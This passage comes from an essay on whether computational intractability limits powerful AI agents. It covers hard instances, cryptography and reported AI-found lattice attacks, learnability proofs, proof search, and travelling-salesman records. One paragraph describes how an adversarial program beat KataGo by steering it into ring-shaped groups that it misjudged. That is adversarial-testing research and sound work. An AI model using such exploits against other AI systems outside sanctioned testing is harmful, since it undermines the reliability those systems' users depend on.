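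This partly answers the worry that finding hard instances may take as long as solving them. But the opponent has to know the program and spend more computing time than the program needs on inputs of length n. The resulting formula may also be easy for a different program, so it is harder to construct hard formulas for an agent that can switch methods or whose methods are secret.

In competitive games, both players face the same position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time in the worst case. A player can steer towards complicated positions, but only has to play better than the opponent to win. The hardness of perfect play therefore does little to protect a weaker player from a stronger one.

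Strong players can still have weaknesses that an opponent finds by searching. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by steering KataGo into positions with large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo evaluated wrongly. Human amateurs could copy the strategy. People could see the danger on the same board, so the failure came from a flaw in how KataGo evaluates positions and is evidence about hostile inputs, not intractability.

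Cryptographers come closest to deliberately drawing problems from a hard distribution. Bitcoin, for example, requires the computers that maintain its ledger to find an input that a hash function maps to a number below a very low target. Nobody has published a method much better than trying inputs one by one, and the system adjusts the target so that all the computers together need about ten minutes to succeed. Better methods for scheduling or logistics would not help an agent here unless it also found a weakness in the hash function.

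### The lattice results of November 2026

All of these locks rest on assumptions about average-case hardness, which AI systems have recently begun to test. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports attacks on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude worked on the HAWK attack for about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38 steps for the smallest version of HAWK, a factor of about 67 million. For the largest version, the estimate fell from 2^288 to 2^182 steps, which is still far too many to carry out. The attack still takes exponential time, and neither result affected systems in use.

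The results Anthropic published on 30 November concern structured lattices. In an ordinary LWE cipher, a 256-by-256 block of the equations takes 65,536 random numbers to write down. In a structured one, the first row determines the rest, because each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around. This makes keys much smaller and arithmetic faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure, so cryptographers had treated structured lattices as about as hard as generic ones.

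Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. For a fixed number of blocks, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of a block. The best earlier attacks took exponential time. Suppose the algorithm took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps. If a cipher's designer doubled n from 256 to 512, the number of steps would rise only from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

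The actual number of operations needed at n = 256 is far higher than 2^64, because the notation hides large factors. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, 21 independent cryptographers formed a panel to review the findings. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation than that and are already impractical. The new speed-up appears as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks.

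Like Culberson's theorem, the new result describes only how the work grows with size, so it gives no reason to think that a key of today's size is weak.

CIRG still expects others to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether the improvements will extend to the standards. Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Three further papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic's model found no better attack on these and strengthened the theoretical case for their security.

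Theorems like Ajtai's could not have prevented this. The corresponding theorem for structured lattices assumes that structured problems are hard in the worst case. Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev presented it in 2012 as a very strong guarantee. In June, Daniel Bernstein had objected on The cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert today would rely on the theorem's assumption for *ideal lattices*, the most structured kind. The debate over particular families continues.

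A smaller advance applies to ordinary computers. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive an attack from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The attack applies to some structured LWE problems with small secrets and errors. For a problem of size N, it reduces the exponent in the running time from about N to about N/√(log N). When N is one million, the exponent is between four and five times smaller, ignoring constants. The constants are so large that Smart could not name a key size at which the attack would beat existing attacks.

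According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, still-unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, led US agencies to issue warnings on 2 December. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard.

The evidence so far suggests that assumptions about average-case hardness are less stable than defenders of the argument imply, but rarely fail all at once. People had believed that structured lattice problems were hard largely because their own attacks had failed. A more capable searcher found an attack they had missed, but found nothing comparable for unstructured lattices. Designers can also move to larger keys or other problems as results come in, which is why CIRG recommends systems that can quickly switch ciphers.

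### Going around a cipher

Even a perfect cipher limits only an agent that has to break it. An agent that wants the contents of a message may have other ways to get them, because the sender and receiver can both read the message, their devices hold the keys, and people write the software that connects them. Shamir, who broke the Merkle–Hellman cipher, has said that cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated. Max H made the same point about a Sokoban level in a real warehouse.

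An agent can also store encrypted data and wait until somebody finds a better attack or builds a large quantum computer. Ryan says this is why new encryption is needed more urgently than new signatures, since a signature only has to resist forgery while people still rely on it. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum encryption. Messages copied before the change will still be protected only by the old ciphers.

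These detours weaken the argument more for some goals than for others. An agent that wants to know a company's plans may have dozens of sources besides the encrypted file. Someone who has forgotten the password to the only copy of an encrypted archive has no other source if the password was long and random and nobody wrote it down. Someone who has lost a Bitcoin key is in the same position, because the network accepts only a valid signature and nobody can issue a replacement key. For tasks like these, the agent has to solve the instance as posed, and greater skill at persuasion, planning or engineering doesn't help.

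Defenders try to close every route into a system except breaking the cipher, but to succeed they have to find all the others. The cipher is usually the part with the clearest mathematical definition, while the people and devices around it have no comparable proof of security. An agent that can't break the cipher can therefore still get into the system, and no theorem about the cipher rules out an agent gaining an advantage by being better at finding other routes.

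## Whether generality brings the worst case back

The programs that clear Sokoban levels or direct planes around Munich airport succeed because their tasks have structure they can use. Defenders of the argument can reply that a general problem-solving agent can't count on such structure, because it has to handle whatever tasks people give it. If those tasks can be anything at all, some will be hard instances.

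This reply goes back at least to the 1980s, when David Chapman applied complexity theory to robot planning at MIT. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), he showed that no feasible general method could plan for all contingencies. He concluded that human-level AI might be possible in principle, but that none of the approaches of the time had much chance of achieving it.

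### What generality costs by itself

An agent can be general by having many specialised methods. Suppose it has 1,000 of them and can't tell which one suits a new task. It can run them in rotation, one step each, until one produces an answer that passes a check. This takes about 1,000 times as long as the best method would take alone, so if the best method runs in polynomial time, the whole procedure does too.

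In 1973, Leonid Levin extended this idea to a search that runs every possible program, giving a program of L bits about 2^−L of the time. If a specialised program of L bits finds a solution in t steps, Levin's search finds one in roughly 2^L × t steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the instance, so in theory one general solver can match every specialised program to within a constant factor, apart from the checking time. But even for a program of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, the factor is 2^100, which is far too large in practice, so an agent needs a good idea of which methods to try first.

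Generality alone therefore doesn't make easy tasks hard, at least when the agent can check its answers. The argument that generality brings the worst case back also requires a claim about which tasks a general agent receives.

### The universal distribution

The best mathematical support for such a claim comes from Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*. When an algorithm's inputs come from an unknown computable process, they assume the *universal distribution*, which gives a string x the probability 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros are far more probable under this distribution than a typical record of a million coin tosses, because a short program can print the zeros.

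Li and Vitanyi proved that under this distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always finishes is the same as its worst-case running time, up to a constant factor. They illustrate the result with Quicksort. A simple version of this sorting method takes the first item in a list, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. It needs about 11,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items in random order. If the list is already sorted, every division leaves one group empty, and it needs 499,500. Sorted lists have short descriptions, so the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight. They are also common in practice, which is why programmers tend to avoid this version.

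The general proof relies on the fact that an algorithm's worst input has a short description:

1. For each length n, let x_n be the alphabetically first input on which the algorithm takes its maximum time, T(n).
2. Define a distribution P that gives x_n all the probability that the universal distribution spreads over inputs of length n.
3. A program can work out x_n by running the algorithm on every input of that length, so P has a finite description. The universal distribution gives every input at least 1/c of the probability that P gives it, for some constant c. So x_n has at least 1/c of the total weight for its length.
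4. The average time for inputs of length n is therefore at least T(n)/c, and it can't be more than T(n).

It follows that no algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on average under the universal distribution, unless P = NP.

Li and Vitanyi show that the constant c grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes P, and that program has to include the algorithm itself. If the program is 1,000 bits long, c is around 2^1000. For an algorithm that takes 2^n steps in the worst case, the theorem then guarantees an average of at least 2^(n − 1000) steps, which is less than one step until n reaches 1,000. A general agent's program would be much longer. If its shortest description took a megabyte, the guaranteed average would be less than one step, and so uninformative, for inputs shorter than eight million bits.

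Li and Vitanyi argue that real inputs are distributed close to the universal distribution, so averages under it are a better guide than averages over uniformly random inputs. But "close" here allows another factor exponential in the length of a description, this time of the process that generates the inputs. The universal distribution is in effect a mixture of all the distributions that programs can describe. One of them, P, always gives the worst input. An algorithm that is fast on average over the mixture is fast on each distribution in it, but P alone can make an algorithm slow on the mixture even if it is fast on the inputs a user has. For example, a company whose lists arrive in random order can use the simple version of Quicksort without trouble.

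No practical process could supply tasks from P either. A computer would have to run the algorithm on 2^100 inputs to find x_100 by the method in the proof. *Average-Case Complexity* notes that the universal distribution may not be samplable, and cites the theorem as a reason to study more restricted distributions.

Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, studied a more realistic version of the universal distribution that counts only programs that print x quickly. Under a plausible hardness assumption, an efficient program can sample from this version, and it covers all samplable distributions in the way the original covers all computable ones. A problem that is easy on average under this version need not be easy in the worst case, but the time needed to solve an input can be bounded using its *computational depth*, the number of extra bits the shortest fast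 program for printing the input needs compared with the shortest program of any speed. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) states that if a problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution, some algorithm solves each input of length n and depth d in time 2^(O(d + log n)). A later version of this result uses a probabilistic measure of depth and needs no unproven assumption.

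A row of zeros has almost no depth because a short program prints it quickly, and a random string has almost none because even slow programs can't compress it. The worst input x_n may be deep, since computing it from its short description takes an exponential search. If NP problems were easy on average in this sense, only deep instances could be hard, and fast processes rarely produce them. But if today's ciphers are secure, NP problems are not all easy on average, since a random RSA key, for example, is shallow but hard to break.

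### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch* theorems support a similar argument about learning. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible rules. Suppose a rule labels each of the eight three-bit strings 0 or 1, and a learner sees seven of the labels. Two of the 256 possible rules fit those seven labels, and they give the eighth string different labels. If all rules are equally likely, every learner predicts the eighth label correctly half the time.

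The theorem depends on that "if". For strings of 100 bits, a rule is a table of 2^100 labels, and nearly all such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself. Nothing in an agent's surroundings could store one. By contrast, under the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 to predict how sequences continue, a learner that prefers simple rules does well if computing time doesn't matter. So one theorem assumes a world where a learner can infer nothing about the future from the past, while the other assumes a world with regularities of every kind, including some to which the agent is especially vulnerable.

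### The claim that human behaviour is unlearnable

Building an agent might be infeasible even if its tasks are manageable. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no efficient method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They conclude that a system resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that any AI built in the meantime is a "decoy".

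They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw unlimited error-free examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, the set B_s contains the human-like ones for situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

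The program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, provided it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 10 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess picks one 10% of the time. With a margin of 1/n and situations of 1,000 bits, the program needs to pick one only 10.1% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

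The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always tell which. But a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would provide one:

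1. Give the labelled strings to the learning method, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
3. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

Since no efficient method can do this reliably, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method can learn human-like behaviour.

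Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step, which gives the method examples from an arbitrary distribution when the method only has to work on examples of human behaviour. The proof assumes nothing about human behaviour except that an efficient program can sample from D. It would work equally well if D were ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify more than a decade ago. It would even work for telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is trivial to learn.

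Guerzhoy reads the proof as showing that every efficient learning method fails on some samplable distribution. Theorists had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. The mistake repeats the third premise, with distributions in place of instances.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn photographs easily because their design suits the structure of images. Another repair would point to something people do that no learner could predict, such as encrypting messages by hand with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that this is an unnatural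 requirement. Other people can't predict the encrypted text without the key either, and the task may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps.

The theorem's low bar makes it easier to compare with experience. Suppose the situation is the text so far, a behaviour is the next word out of 100,000, and a person might plausibly write 100 of those words. A random guess is right 0.1% of the time, while current language models choose a plausible word nearly every time, so they clear that bar by a huge margin at the lengths people actually write. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes growth with n across all samplable distributions, but it does show that written language is not one of the bad distributions at these lengths.

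Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated this kind of evidence, arguing that impressive systems go wrong in exponentially many situations and that rigorous tests reveal these failures. That may be true of particular systems, but it doesn't fill the gap in the proof. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it significant that the distribution D has to be samplable. That restriction still allows cryptographic functions and "people" who produce only gibberish. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article listed by Radboud University. Guerzhoy's criticism appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof.

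Van Rooij's earlier work suggests a better use for the theorem. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* describes a study of human communication in which van Rooij and others showed that a general model was intractable. They called this "merely the fruitful starting point" and then found realistic restrictions that made the model tractable. Researchers taking the same approach to learning would look for which features of human behaviour make it easier to learn than an arbitrary distribution.

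In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from evolution that if physical processes can't efficiently produce beings that use language, then our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* accepts that we are such an accident, on the grounds that even the least likely events happen somewhere in an infinite universe, and observers exist only where this one happened. Guerzhoy's argument is weak evidence against van Rooij and colleagues in any case, because evolution shows that minds can arise, but it didn't learn from a record of human behaviour and so doesn't show that such a record is enough to build one.

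### General search in a realistic environment

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, observes that people can do a great variety of jobs reasonably well, including many they do only once. He defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or does well on it. Such a process needs to solve many of the problems that come up in a realistic environment. It doesn't need to solve every problem, or even every problem with a short description, which Wentworth notes would be NP-hard. By this definition, the universal distribution is the wrong test of generality.

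Wentworth also argues that search breaks a problem into parts rather than producing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks first at the tightest constraint, usually the calendar. After finding a free hour, they pick the shop closest to where they will be and leave the exact route for later. Each decision rules out a huge number of plans without the shopper considering them individually. Larger problems break down in a similar way. A planner can split a route from Los Angeles to Seattle at Sacramento and use the same search to find both parts.

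A search like this needs heuristics, and most heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance helps in planning a road trip but not in moderating an online debate. Wentworth offers two reasons why an agent doesn't have to find new heuristics from scratch for each task. First, an agent can use general methods to generate them, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints, as planners like FF do automatically. Second, heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. The laws of physics, the agent's budget and the hours in its day constrain nearly everything it does. A person with little free time can start with the calendar whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a visit to the cinema.

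The distance functions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for planners fit this account fairly well. Each one worked for any goal in its domain, and together they did much better than FF's heuristic. But they gained almost nothing in Sokoban, so knowing the environment doesn't always help much.

A goal can make a problem hard even when the rules stay the same, and Wentworth's account assumes this doesn't happen. An agent that can instantly multiply two 300-digit primes may be unable to recover them from their product. A warehouse can also be easy to clear for one arrangement of storage squares and very hard for another. People choose most of their goals with some idea of what is achievable, so they avoid many of the hard ones. An agent given goals by an opponent, or by someone with no idea what was feasible, would lose that protection.

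The environment also has to stay similar. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires *exact* learning, which means being right on every input, not just on most inputs from the training distribution. It describes experiments in which models were perfect on new examples from their training distribution but no better than chance on examples from another, even though the experimenters hadn't chosen that distribution to make them fail. This is good evidence that learned shortcuts can work on a narrower range of inputs than they seem to. But people don't get every input right, so by this standard they would lack general intelligence too.

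### Proof search

Theorem proving tests these ideas well because the general problem is provably hard, yet AI systems have recently had great success at proving theorems. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. In modern terms, the input is a statement and a string of n 1s, and the question is whether the statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols.

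Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is also NP-hard, because we can test whether a logical formula is satisfiable by looking for a short proof of the statement "this formula is satisfiable". If it is, a short proof can consist of an assignment and the steps showing that it makes the formula true. If it isn't, a sound system has no proof of the statement at any length. An efficient program for finding short proofs would therefore solve every problem in NP. Without a limit on length, the problem is undecidable.

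Programs have nevertheless become very good at finding proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaProof learned from millions of problems that a program had translated into Lean. To solve a hard problem, it generates variants and practises on them, much as Curry practises on easier versions of a Sokoban level. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, for a combined score at the silver-medal level.

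Two years later, AI systems were settling long-open questions, including whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Some of these questions took surprisingly little work. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced that this was false. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports eight later attempts at the problem by a model released nearly a month before the announcement, with web search turned off. The model was told to brainstorm, carry out its ideas and review the result. All eight attempts produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, using an average of about 107,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

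These results are a strong reason not to infer that a particular problem is intractable because it belongs to an NP-hard class or because people have long failed to solve it. Erdős's conjecture had stood for 80 years, but it was a single instance, and how hard it was to settle depended on which ideas the searcher had.

But mathematicians choose conjectures that connect to existing theory, and often ones they have reason to believe are true. They can then build much of a proof from earlier theorems, and a good idea can replace an enormous search. The unit distance experiment was even more selective, because the researchers already knew that another AI system had found a disproof.

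It is easy to write down statements that the same systems would be unable to settle. One example is "the smaller prime factor of this number ends in 3", where the number is a 617-digit public RSA key. If the statement is true, it has a short proof, which gives the two primes, shows that they are prime and multiplies them. But finding that proof means factoring the number. A program that could prove every statement that has a short proof would therefore break RSA, and disproving Erdős's conjecture is not progress towards such a program.

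The Computational Complexity post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) calls this combination "Optiland", a world in which AI delivers most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP while ciphers stay secure. The post separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that we can efficiently find anything we can efficiently check. Progress in AI has made the looser idea seem truer for the problems people care about, but it hasn't settled the conjecture.

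Other statements are out of reach because their proofs are too long to write down. Gödel also showed that some short theorems have only extremely long proofs in a given system, and no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Better search can't shorten these proofs for an agent that stays within the system, but the agent might find a short proof by adding a new axiom, if it has good reason to trust the axiom.

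Theorem proving also gives an agent a reliable way to check its answers, which many tasks don't. A system that writes proofs in Lean can make thousands of attempts, throw away the failures and learn from the successes. Running many methods in rotation works for the same reason. Without a check, the agent can't tell when to stop, and a persuasive wrong answer may look as good as a right one. A company choosing where to build a factory, for example, sees the result of one decision, years later, and never finds out how the other sites would have done. The lack of a check doesn't make a task intractable, and people often handle such tasks tolerably well, but success in mathematics is weaker evidence about them.

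## What a stronger agent gains when cost grows exponentially

Even an agent that picks its methods well will meet some tasks where the work grows exponentially with size, at least with every known method. The argument's fifth premise is that a stronger agent gains little on these tasks. In the usual illustration, a computer a thousand times faster handles only ten more items, but that assumes each extra item doubles the work.

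### What a million times more computing buys

Suppose a task of size n takes b^n steps. An agent that can run B steps can handle sizes up to log B / log b, so multiplying its computing by C raises that limit by log C / log b. The table compares an agent that can run 10^12 steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second, with one that can run a million times as many.

| b | Largest n with 10^12 steps | Largest n with 10^18 steps | Gain |
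|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 290 | 435 | 145 |
| 1.01 | 2,780 | 4,170 | 1,390 |

In every row, the stronger agent handles tasks 1.5 times as large, because 18 is 1.5 times 12. A courier would care whether that means 20 more stops or 1,390, but knowing that cost grows exponentially isn't enough to tell which.

Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) point out in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* that electrical power rises in proportion to computing power, so programs that need exponential time will eventually need exponential power too. For example, a million 100-watt computers need 100 megawatts unless the hardware becomes more efficient.

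### Lowering the base

A better method can help far more than better hardware. If the weaker agent in the table still has 10^12 steps but finds a method that lowers b from 2 to 1.1, the largest problem it can solve grows from size 40 to size 290. Reaching size 290 with the old method would take about 10^75 times as much computing.

William Cook opens the University of Waterloo's *2,079,471 stars* with a popular warning about the travelling salesman problem, that the universe will end before anyone finds the best route through 28 cities. This is roughly right for a program that tries every route, because checking about 5 × 10^27 round trips at a billion per second would take 170 billion years. But in 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method. For each set of cities already visited and each city the route could have reached last, it stores only the shortest route that visits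 those cities and ends there. For 28 cities this takes about 200 billion steps, or three and a half minutes at a billion steps per second. The number of steps still roughly doubles with each extra city.

For 3-SAT, trying every assignment gives b = 2, and Uwe Schöning's 1999 randomised method lowers it to about 1.33. The method starts from a random assignment, finds a clause that the assignment breaks, and flips one of the clause's three variables at random. Any solution must differ from the current assignment on at least one of those three, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to that solution. After 3n flips without success, the method starts again. Ignoring smaller factors, 10^12 steps are enough for about 96 variables in the worst case instead of 40. Later methods lowered b to about 1.31.

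The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 appears to go much further, since it brings b as close to 1 as we like for large enough n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of roughly n log log n / √(log n). The saving grows extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, the exponent is still two thirds of n when n is 2^100.

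Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier ones only beyond 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and that no algorithm built on the same general plan can be faster than them below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so for any formula an agent could write down, the best running-time guarantee for 3-SAT is still about 1.31^n.

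Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older conjecture, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* of 1990, that satisfiability takes more than 2^(n^c) steps in the worst case for every c below 1, such as 0.99. They show that many lower bounds based on the refuted hypothesis still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. These bounds vary a lot between problems. For finding the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, the exponent is close to √n instead of n, and known algorithms nearly match it. If the cost is 2^√n, a million times more computing raises the largest feasible n from about 1,590 to 3,570.

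The new algorithms don't carry over to every hard problem. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) needed a separate proof that splitting a network into tight clusters by changing at most k links can be done in c^k steps for any c above 1, apart from a polynomial factor. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) found no similar method for several problems in which the chosen points must form one connected network.

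### Exact tours of 80,000 stops

Exact methods have solved real travelling salesman problems far larger than these worst-case bounds would suggest. The University of Waterloo's list of records begins with a 49-city problem that George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved in 1954. The largest on record, according to Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, has 85,900 points and comes from chip design at Bell Laboratories. A program called Concorde solved it in 2005–06. If each extra city had doubled the work, this problem would have needed 2^85,851 times as much computing as the 49-city one.

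To prove that a tour is the shortest, Concorde first relaxes the rules. A real tour uses each link between two cities either fully or not at all, and uses exactly two links at every city. The relaxed version may use any fraction of a link, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. Every real tour satisfies the relaxed rules, so the length of the shortest relaxed solution is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. The program then raises this bound by adding rules that all tours satisfy but the relaxed solution violates. When it can't raise the bound any more, it picks a link and splits the problem in two, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't.

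Much of the recent progress has come from splitting the problem into subproblems more cleverly. In 2016, proving that a tour of 49,603 historic sites in the US was the shortest possible took 830,505 subproblems and about 231 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2025, a tour of 81,998 South Korean bars took only 2,121 subproblems and 44 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The team spent much longer on each subproblem and compared 16 ways of splitting it before choosing one. They say they may have been lucky with this map, because running enough trials to find out would take too much computing time.

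### Nearly shortest tours

The fourth premise is that an agent must solve instances exactly as posed. In the Korean computation, most of the work went into proving that the tour was optimal. Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program found the best tour within a day or so of receiving the data, and the team needed about two more months to show that no shorter one existed.

Without that demand, much larger instances become manageable. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best known tour of 1,904,711 towns and other places around the world is 7,515,756 km long. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025. No tour can be shorter than 7,512,218 km, so his is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible.

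No agent, however intelligent, can therefore shorten this 7.5-million-km tour by more than about 3,538 km. A stronger agent has little left to gain on this task only because heuristics have already found a nearly optimal tour. The record tour of June 2003 was 0.036% longer than today's.

Size alone doesn't determine how close the heuristics get to the shortest tour. Cook and Helsgaun's tour of 2,079,471 stars is within 0.00074% of the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *265,637,087 Stars* reports a tour within 0.023%, and its *1,331,906,450 Stars* reports one within 0.38%. The team attributes the 0.38% mainly to a weak lower bound and thinks the tour is much better than that.

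### What an approximation can guarantee

These percentages are for particular maps, and guarantees that hold for every map are much weaker. An *approximation algorithm* guarantees an answer within a stated factor of the best one on every instance. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, an algorithm that Nicos Christofides described in 1976 always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied proved in 2013 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within 0.8% of the shortest.

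The world tour is about 17 times closer than that to the shortest possible length. This doesn't contradict the 2013 theorem, which is about distances that a reduction produces. Points on a map are easier. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in 1996 that, for a flat map, an efficient algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour.

Some problems allow no guaranteed improvement on a very crude method. If each clause of a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, tossing a coin for each variable satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fixed share, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

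The *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would extend this kind of limit to a huge family of problems. Imagine a network whose points need colours, with a rule on each link that pairs each colour at one end with one at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that the task becomes NP-hard once a few rules conflict. If it is true, then with enough colours no efficient algorithm can even distinguish networks where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where none obeys more than 1%, unless P = NP.

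OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that a proof would identify the best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible. For example, suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the pairs on average. An algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the 2026 proof implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

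This is still a statement about the worst case. If the guests belong to two feuding families, the host can separate every pair of rivals by following the rivalries from one guest to the next. Even the worst case doesn't require b^n time, because Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a subexponential algorithm for unique games in 2010.

For other problems, even a poor approximation can be hard to find. One example is the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists, among OpenAI's 2026 results, a proof that this problem is hard to approximate even within a factor that grows as a power of the lattice's dimension. An agent that accepts approximate answers therefore gains a great deal on some NP-hard problems and very little on others.

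### Changing the method or the task

Gwern lists several other ways around a hard problem, including running a randomised method repeatedly. If a method misses an existing solution half the time, 60 independent runs will all miss it about once in 10^18, which is less likely than a hardware fault. Randomness probably won't make an NP-hard problem easy, but it can lower b, as in Schöning's method.

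Gwern thinks changing the problem matters more in practice. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but its owners can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its position. A self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. A courier firm that can't find a schedule for nine vans can hire a tenth van.

These changes cost money and need somebody's permission, so they favour an agent with resources and authority over a program that only receives a list of addresses and can't hire a van.

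### Protein folding

Naam's follow-up post counted some forms of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems, so later developments in protein folding are a good test of the argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that proteins can't try them all, because many fold within seconds.

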